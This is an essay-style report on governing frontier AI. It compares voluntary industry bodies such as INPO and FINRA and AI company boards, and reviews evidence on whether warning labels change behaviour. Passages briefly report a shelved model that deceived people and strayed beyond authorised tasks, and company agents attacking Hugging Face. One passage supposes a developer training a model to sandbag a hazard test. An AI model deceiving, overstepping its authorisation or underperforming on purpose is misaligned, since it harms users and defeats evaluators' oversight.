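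Even with all these advantages, INPO needed the government. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked best after the regulator, the NRC, had stopped the plant from earning money. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, where operators slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and more visits and letters followed, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to close in March 1987. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

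Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, and no American plant has had another meltdown. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both bodies also missed a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had let the plant run for several weeks past the inspection date its own staff first wanted.

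In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can do important work in AI. But they chose two industries in which such bodies had helped, and voluntary schemes have done less well in others. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members were improving their environmental record more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme had no independent inspections at the time and hardly ever punished anyone. Between 2004 and 2008, the SEC ran a voluntary scheme for supervising large investment banks. The SEC's chairman ended it after Bear Stearns collapsed, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

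AI companies are only partly affected by each other's accidents. A catastrophe at one could bring strict rules for all, but after a smaller accident customers can switch to a competitor. No law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes. The companies also compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would not welcome an engineer on loan from a rival. Congress could create shared liability for AI like the nuclear industry's, which would give each company a reason to worry about the least careful one, but they would still be competitors.

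New companies may not accept this arrangement, even in nuclear power. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers, although INPO says it is talking to most of the leading newcomers. Many of these start-ups have never built a reactor. Some doubt that a system designed for large plants suits small ones, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC settles its own rules. Start-ups may also see INPO as an added cost, whereas utilities that remember Three Mile Island see it as protection. An AI standards body would have to deal with new companies like these every year.

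### FINRA's record

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, can fine its members or expel them, so it does not have to rely on embarrassment. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty ever, over misleading information and system failures that harmed customers. It can also ban an individual from the industry, which punishes the person responsible without closing the firm. None of the AI plans includes a comparable power over the managers who approve a release.

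FINRA's best-known failures involved two frauds that collapsed within months of each other. Bernard Madoff, who had once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history from a firm whose brokerage was a FINRA member. FINRA said the fraud took place in a part of the business outside its authority, but its own review found that examiners had missed warning signs. The same review found that at least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, also failed to act on detailed warnings about Madoff, so government supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be caught.

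Day-to-day discipline has critics too. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA had made many of the records public, so the new employers could have checked. By contrast, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA had grown more distant from the industry without becoming properly accountable to the public, so that it acted like a government regulator without the usual limits on one.

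FINRA's record can't show how much fraud it prevents, because there is no similar group of brokers without a FINRA to compare with American ones. The record does suggest that small members are the easiest to expel, whereas Robinhood paid its fine and stayed in business. Every member of a similar body for frontier AI companies would be at least as hard to expel as Robinhood.

### AI companies' own boards

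In March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Some also criticised the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. The case shows how easily a company can abolish a body it set up voluntarily. It doesn't show whether Google would have followed the council's advice, because the council never met.

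OpenAI's board had far more formal power, because it governed the non-profit that controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

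The evidence is mixed on the common view that this was a safety board trying and failing to stop a dangerous company. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products did not cause the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that their position might have been weak whatever their reasons. The episode does show that legal control over an AI company gives a board little power if the staff can take their knowledge to a competitor over a weekend. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the executives could not move the reactor, and a regulator had already closed it.

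OpenAI set up a new safety committee in May 2024 with Altman on it. He left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay a release until it was satisfied. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the committee keep the power to halt a release. This is an improvement on 2023, because the company can no longer abolish the committee without answering to the two states. But the committee meets in private, so if the public never hears of a veto, outsiders can't tell whether the members approved everything or managers withdrew models before the committee had to refuse them. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging the influence of Google DeepMind's internal council, which recommends whether a project should go ahead.

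The clearest case of restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

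No American law required OpenAI to shelve the model. The decision is good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for companies to hold back a product, and so makes their safety tests just for show. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of outside oversight, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and set the standards. Public pressure may have helped, since the decision came about two months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

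OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or strays into other people's systems, so a failed alignment test is partly a sign of a bad product. A model that obeys every instruction and can also help design a pathogen would be a harder test of the company's restraint, because most customers would be happy with it. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outside evaluator with the test results for both models could check whether the company had fixed the problem or relaxed the standard.

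## Do warning symbols and labels change behaviour?

A warning can fail at any of four stages: people may not notice it, not understand it, not believe it, or not act on it. If 80% of the people who reached each stage got past it, only about 41% would act (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so a label could do well when each stage is tested separately and still not change what most people do. But people don't always go through the stages in order. Some warnings have made people behave more safely than weaker warnings did, even though people understood the danger no better or thought it no more likely.

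### Noticing

Web browsers used to rely on small signs, such as a padlock beside the address, to show whether a connection was secure. Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people browsing normally, and none looked at the padlock. Akhawe and Felt (2013) review this and other laboratory studies of browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. In one, Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to imitation websites, a fraud called phishing. When Internet Explorer showed a warning that did not interrupt them, 90% of participants fell for the trick. When the warning did interrupt them, 45% fell for it in Internet Explorer and none did in Firefox. The groups were small, but a gap between 90% and zero is too large to be chance.

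Warnings can also work when they are right beside the hazard. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures* (2025), Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues had 100 young people in Florida smoke a waterpipe in two 45-minute sessions. The device carried pictures of the health effects in one session but not in the other. The smokers inhaled less of the toxic smoke when the pictures were there. The researchers didn't test the same pictures on the tobacco packet, so the result can't show how much the position mattered.

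Few people look for more information about a danger. Akhawe and Felt studied certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of these warnings, and no Firefox user in the study opened the technical details. A similarly small share of an AI product's users would probably see a hazard label inside a long system card.

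### Two ways to make a symbol understandable

In 1966 Charles Baldwin, an engineer at Dow Chemical, toured American laboratories for the National Cancer Institute to find out why their staff kept having accidents with dangerous microbes. He found a different warning sign almost everywhere. The Army used an inverted blue triangle and the Navy a pink rectangle. *The Biohazard Warning Symbol* (Shea, 2025) describes how Baldwin's team set out to design one sign for everybody. It had to be striking, unlike any other symbol, and easy to recognise, remember and stencil. It also had to look the same from every angle, in case a barrel tipped over, and be acceptable to people of different ethnic backgrounds.

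Dow's artists drew more than 40 designs, and the team tested six of them on 300 people from 25 cities. Participants saw the six mixed in with 18 familiar images, such as the Texaco star and Mr Peanut, and guessed what each one meant. A week later they saw 60 symbols and picked out the ones they remembered. The team chose a design that was among the easiest to remember and whose meaning was the hardest to guess. 99% Invisible's *Biohazard* quotes Baldwin as saying he wanted a symbol with no meaning "so we could educate people as to what it means".

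Baldwin and Robert Runkle of the National Cancer Institute presented the biohazard symbol in the journal *Science* in 1967, and it became a world standard in 1986. Shea believes it has done a great deal for safety but says the effect is hard to quantify. The tests measured how well people remembered the symbol, and someone who remembers it may still ignore it.

The radiation trefoil, which dates from 1946, also has to be learned, and some of the people who most needed to know it didn't. In September 1987, two men took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, to sell as scrap. A junkyard owner noticed that the material inside glowed blue and gave pieces of it to family and friends. None of the people who handled it knew it was radioactive. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. In a similar accident in Thailand in 2000, the machine carried a trefoil,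 but the scrap workers who opened it didn't know the sign, and there was no warning in Thai. Three people died.

ISO's *Ionizing-radiation warning* (2007) attributes past radiation deaths and injuries to misunderstanding of the trefoil symbol. ISO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore added another symbol for the most dangerous radioactive sources. It has a red background and shows a trefoil giving off waves, a skull and crossbones, and a running person. Its designers tried many candidates on children in several countries, according to the Health Physics Society, and the polling company Gallup then tested the best ones on people of different ages and education levels.

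| | Biohazard symbol | Additional radiation symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Someone trained to know it | Anyone, including people who can't read |
| People in the main test | 300 in 25 cities | 1,650 in 11 countries |
| What counted as success | People remembered it but couldn't guess its meaning | People understood "danger, stay away" |
| Where it goes | Rooms, containers, equipment and laboratory animals | Close to the source, if possible under the device's cover |

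IAEA's *New Symbol Launched to Warn Public About Radiation Dangers* (2007) quotes Carolyn Mac Kenzie, who helped develop the symbol, as saying, "We can't teach the world about radiation." The symbol is well designed and well placed. It sits under the machine's cover, so hospital staff who use the machine every day never see it and can't get used to it. A scrap dealer who removes the cover sees it just before reaching the real danger. The standard forbids putting the symbol on building doors or shipping containers.

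Designers of an AI hazard symbol would have to choose between an abstract symbol and a picture. An abstract symbol would work only where somebody trains people to read it. A picture that anyone can understand has to show a familiar danger, and it is hard to draw an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen.

### Pass marks and chemical pictograms

Standards bodies set thresholds for how well people must understand a safety symbol. The American standard requires at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% "critical confusions", which are answers that could lead someone into danger. An older ISO standard required 67% correct answers. Suppose 100 people look at Sandberg's sign for autonomous devices, and 86 correctly say that the machine may move by itself. The sign would still fail the American test if eight of the others thought the eye on the sign meant "look in here", because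 that mistake could lead them to put their heads near the machine, and 8% is over the limit for critical confusions.

The biohazard symbol would have failed a comprehension test in 1967 because its designers deliberately chose a shape with no existing meaning. Pass marks make most sense for signs that untrained people must understand at first sight.

Chemical labels are a better guide to what to expect from a set of AI symbols. Since the early 2000s the United Nations has promoted nine standard pictograms for chemical hazards, and most large economies now use them. Studies in several countries have found that people usually recognise the skull and crossbones and the flame. Far fewer understand the symbol for long-term damage to health, a human figure with a star-shaped burst on its chest. People also confuse the flame over a circle, which marks chemicals that make other things burn, with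 the ordinary flame. They best understand pictures of things they already fear. Most AI hazards are more like long-term damage to health, since the harm is delayed, invisible or done to someone else. When the United States adopted the pictograms in 2012, it required employers to train their workers to read them, so regulators evidently didn't expect workers to understand the pictures without training.

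### Believing

People may understand a warning but not believe it. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared the harm done by American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. Where false alarms had been more common by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected. Residents had presumably learned that most warnings came to nothing. A cautious AI review board would also raise false alarms, which could make people less likely to believe its later warnings.

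Whether people heed a warning also depends on how much they trust the thing it appears on. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a website known to spread malicious software. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may not have believed the warning when it appeared on a well-known site. Users of a popular chatbot could also disbelieve a warning about it after hundreds of harmless conversations.

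Repetition weakens even a warning that is always true. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review of 35 studies, includes one that followed smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. In that study, both picture and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's lasted better than Britain's. The smokers had no reason to think the warnings were false. An AI label would therefore need new designs from time to time even if it never raised a false alarm, and people would have to learn each new design.

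### Smokers

The best evidence that a label can change behaviour comes from *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016), a randomised trial with 2,149 American smokers. The smokers brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks. For a random half of them, staff covered the top half of each pack, front and back, with a picture of the harm smoking does and a short text. The others got one of the usual text warnings on the side of the pack.

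| Over four weeks | Text only | Pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for the last seven days | 3.8% | 5.7% |

Given the margin of error, the true increase in attempts to quit could be between about two and ten percentage points. The results rely on reports from the smokers, who knew that the study was about labels.

The pictures made smokers more afraid and led to more conversations about quitting, but the two groups thought harm from smoking equally likely. Smokers already knew that cigarettes were dangerous, so they had little left to learn. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior* reports that the researchers later concluded the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable. Hazard symbols are less upsetting and less memorable, and even a memorable one like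 the biohazard sign doesn't make people feel sick.

A longer trial found weaker effects. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) sold cigarettes to 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. About a third got their usual packs, and the rest got packs that were either blank or had graphic warnings with pictures of gangrene and throat cancer. After three months, smokers with graphic warnings thought about quitting more often than those with ordinary packs, but they smoked about as much and were no more likely to have quit.

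The two trials are compatible. Brewer and colleagues accepted people who wanted to quit, and a reminder is most useful to someone who already intends to. The San Diego trial was also too small to detect an effect like the earlier trial's, which was an extra 1.9 percentage points of quitters. In a group of 118, that would have been about two people. Together, the trials suggest that a vivid warning prompts some willing people to act and does little for the rest. That can still be worthwhile when tens of millions of people see the warning.

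### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt measured how often people continued to a website despite a browser warning. They used data that browsers collected from volunteers, covering more than 25 million real warnings in 2013.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% continued | 23.2% continued |
| Phishing | 9.1% continued | 18.0% continued |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% continued | 70.2% continued |

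Most security experts had expected worse because earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored nearly all warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory influenced them to continue past the warnings, for instance because they felt safe there.

The warnings about malicious software were almost always correct. Many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so people were often right to ignore them. Chrome users ignored the most common certificate warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for a rarer one about expired certificates, and they clicked through the common one faster. Habituation could explain this, but the common warning may also have appeared on less important websites.

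Part of the gap between the two browsers comes from how they handled warnings. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a certificate, while Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Suppose a woman leaves one suspicious site but continues to another nine times. Firefox would count one warning ignored out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten, though she behaved the same way in both. Chrome also didn't let people continue to some important sites, so its figures mostly covered unimportant ones.

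Expertise did not seem to make people more careful. On Firefox, users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, ignored 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. People who ran the earliest test versions of Chrome ignored 55% of its warnings about malicious software. Experts may feel confident enough to take the risk, but Akhawe and Felt did not measure skill directly, and the pattern did not hold for every warning.

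Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the safe choice a prominent button and the other choice harder to find. The share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the designers' attempt to make the danger easier to understand failed. A warning that makes the safe choice easy can therefore work even if readers don't understand the problem. A printed symbol has no button, so it works only if readers already know what to do.

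### Labels that change the product

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to any of roughly 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings appear on so many products and buildings that they have become a joke. The journalist Lauren Kirchner cites a complaint in a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School paper that such warnings fail to distinguish "between wolves and puppies". Someone who sees the same label on a dangerous solvent and a nearly harmless lamp will soon ignore it on both.

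The chemical industry also objects that the law labels hazards, not risks. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council told The Spokesman-Review that the mere presence of a chemical does not mean it can do harm. That objection is only partly fair, because Scientific American explains that businesses must warn people only when exposure exceeds a safe standard. But the label looks the same just above the limit as it does at a hundred times the limit, so shoppers learn very little about the risk. At the end of 2024 California adopted rules that require short warnings to name at least one chemical for each type of harm, according to Sidley's *New Changes to California's Proposition 65 Short-Form Warning Labels* (2025). Businesses have until 2028 to switch to the new wording, which will help people look up the chemical but won't include the amount.

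Companies seem to have paid much more attention than shoppers. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% of them said the law had led businesses to change their products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said it had also changed what they sold outside California. Companies did not want to print the word "cancer" on a product, and they feared lawsuits.

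Managers have reason to exaggerate how responsibly they behave, and 32 is a small sample. Blood and urine tests give some independent support. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) describes a study that found lower levels of several chemicals in Americans' bodies after California listed them. Other laws and bad publicity may explain part of the decline. Companies also replaced some listed chemicals with close relatives. Levels of BPA, which is used in plastics, fell, but levels of the similar BPS rose. Cato Institute's *Too Much Questionable Information* found little or no evidence that the law affected cancer rates in California. However, cancer can take decades to develop and has many causes, so an effect would be hard to detect even if the law worked.

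The United States' register of toxic releases had a similar effect without a label. A 1986 law, passed after the Bhopal disaster, made factories report how much of each listed chemical they released. James Hamilton found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade, although hardly any residents consulted the register.

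However, the factories measured their own releases. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from government air monitors, which did not show the large reductions that the factories had reported for lead and nitric acid. Disclosure gives a company a reason to improve its figures, but it can do that without reducing the danger.

### The restaurant grades that may not have worked

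Restaurant hygiene grades used to be the favourite example of a label that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the change. The label seemed ideal because customers saw it at the door, understood it at once and could eat somewhere else.

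Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found another explanation. Southern California had an outbreak of salmonella before the grades arrived, and admissions fell when it ended. With a better comparison group, they found no sign that the grades had reduced illness. Ho had earlier shown that in New York a restaurant's score at one inspection was a poor predictor of its score at the next, partly because inspectors differed. Many restaurants also scored just well enough for an A.

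The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner in ways that hospital records don't capture. But a simple, visible grade can't be better than the inspection behind it. AILuminate's margin of error is wide, so a company that chose a "Good" chatbot over a "Fair" one might gain nothing.

### An alert with nothing to do

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours. Officials raised it from yellow to orange several times, and in 2006 they set the level for flights from Britain to red. The public was supposed to be more watchful under orange than under yellow, but people could not tell from the colour where to look or what to avoid.

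A review panel in 2009 found a worrying lack of public confidence in the scale, though it thought the system had been more useful to police forces and companies, which had plans for each level. The government dropped the colours in April 2011. The alerts that replaced them describe a particular threat and expire on a set date unless officials renew them.

A general AI danger level would have the same faults for the public as the scale. If a website announced that the threat from AI had risen to orange, people would have no idea what to do differently. Supporters of the scale could still say that nobody knows how many attacks it deterred.

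### Experiments with AI labels

Most experiments on AI labels study labels for AI-generated text and images. Like watermarks, these labels don't warn of danger, but the experiments are the closest available evidence on how people interpret a standard AI mark.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Many participants misunderstood the AI label, assuming that an AI had written the entire article without human help.

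In another experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved people's opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that. It was arguably sensible for people not to let the label sway them, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But it means a label would be a poor defence against an AI system that is dangerous because it is persuasive.

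Labels can also make unlabelled items look more trustworthy than they should. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with fact-checkers' warnings on false news headlines:

| False headlines | People willing to share them |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees any warnings | 29.8% |
| Headline has a warning | 16.1% |
| Headline has no warning, but others do | 36.2% |

People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as true, so that an unmarked headline no longer looked verified. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a survey of more than 1,300 Americans and Europeans about AI labels on images. When some images were accurately labelled as AI-generated, people found false claims accompanied by real photographs more believable.

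The Impact Assessment Card did better, though in a less demanding test. Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read a one-page card about one supermarket AI system and a full report about another. The two systems were a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers scored the emails from one to five without knowing which document the writer had used.

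| | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public with the card scored higher than compliance experts with the full report, though the two groups had slightly different tasks. Emails scored well if they made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments from the document, so a well-argued email in favour of a dangerous system could get full marks. The test shows that a good summary helps people explain a decision, but not whether it helps them make safer ones. Some participants worried that the card was too simple for a complex decision.

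### What separates success from failure

The clearest successes gave somebody a specific thing to do at the moment when it mattered.

| Warning | What the reader could do | How often it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's malware warning | Leave the website | Rarely, and almost always correctly | People stayed away 93% of the time |
| Chrome's old certificate warning | Leave the website | Often, with many false alarms | People stayed away 30% of the time |
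| Pictures on cigarette packs | Put off a cigarette or try to quit | Whenever they took out the pack | Six more smokers in 100 tried to quit |
| Proposition 65 | Companies could change ingredients | On a vast range of products | Most companies interviewed reported changes |
| Terror alert colours | Nothing specific | All the time | The government gave up after nine years |

These outcomes can't be compared directly, because closing a web page is much easier than giving up nicotine. The cigarette warnings also show that a frequent warning can have some effect. Still, the difference in how people responded to the browser warnings is hard to explain without false alarms, because the same kind of people saw both and could close the page just as easily.

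Proposition 65 warnings break almost every rule for a good warning, yet they still seem to have changed products. A label that shoppers ignore can still worry a manufacturer, whose decision to change a product affects millions of bottles. The manufacturer must also be able to avoid the label by making the product safer. Terror alerts put no similar pressure on terrorists, who did not mind when the alert level changed.

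### Three readers of an AI symbol

A hazard symbol beside a chat box would probably do little for members of the public. Someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day would see it more than 3,600 times a year, nearly always before a harmless conversation about recipes or homework. And if the hazard is that the model could help other people make weapons, closing the app wouldn't make the user safer.

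A warning shown just before a risky step would be more promising. For example, when a personal agent is about to get access to its owner's bank account for the first time, the screen could show a warning that the agent will be able to spend money without asking, with a prominent button that sets a £50 limit. This is closer to Chrome's redesigned warning than to a biohazard sign, and the owner would see it perhaps once a year.

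A true hazard symbol is best suited to data-centre technicians, because their employer can teach them what it means, as Baldwin intended for the biohazard sign. The rule can be short: connect nothing, and call this number. The signs also need to be rare. In a building with 1,000 racks, of which ten hold isolated AI systems, a technician who works on 20 racks a day would meet a marked one about once a week. If the company marked every rack as a precaution, the technician would see 20 signs a day and stop noticing them.

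The sign should mark the isolated equipment and not a particular model, because staff can move a model to another machine in minutes and will not move the sign with it. The Linux users are a reason for caution, since a skilled technician may decide that the rule is meant for beginners. An employer could test whether the sign works by sending a stranger with a cable and a plausible excuse, and counting how many technicians let the stranger plug it in.

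A company choosing a model can refuse to buy, and its staff can read documents and compare products as part of their job. A symbol alone would give them too little information. A short card with test results, their margin of error and the required safeguards would be more useful. If large customers refused to buy models with bad results, developers might make their models safer, as some manufacturers changed their products to avoid Proposition 65 warnings.

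How developers responded would depend on the test. A developer could remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, much like taking lead out of paint. It could also train the model to do badly on the test without removing the knowledge, and the customer would see the same improvement on the card. The factories that reported less lead than monitors could confirm and the companies that replaced BPA with BPS are reasons to worry about the second response.

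Missing labels would also be a problem. Suppose a hospital is comparing three models. Testers gave the first a hazard symbol and cleared the second, but nobody tested the third. If only dangerous models are marked, the second and third look the same, and the third's developer has saved the cost of testing. Pennycook's experiment suggests marking the models that passed as well, or making developers print "not tested" on untested models.
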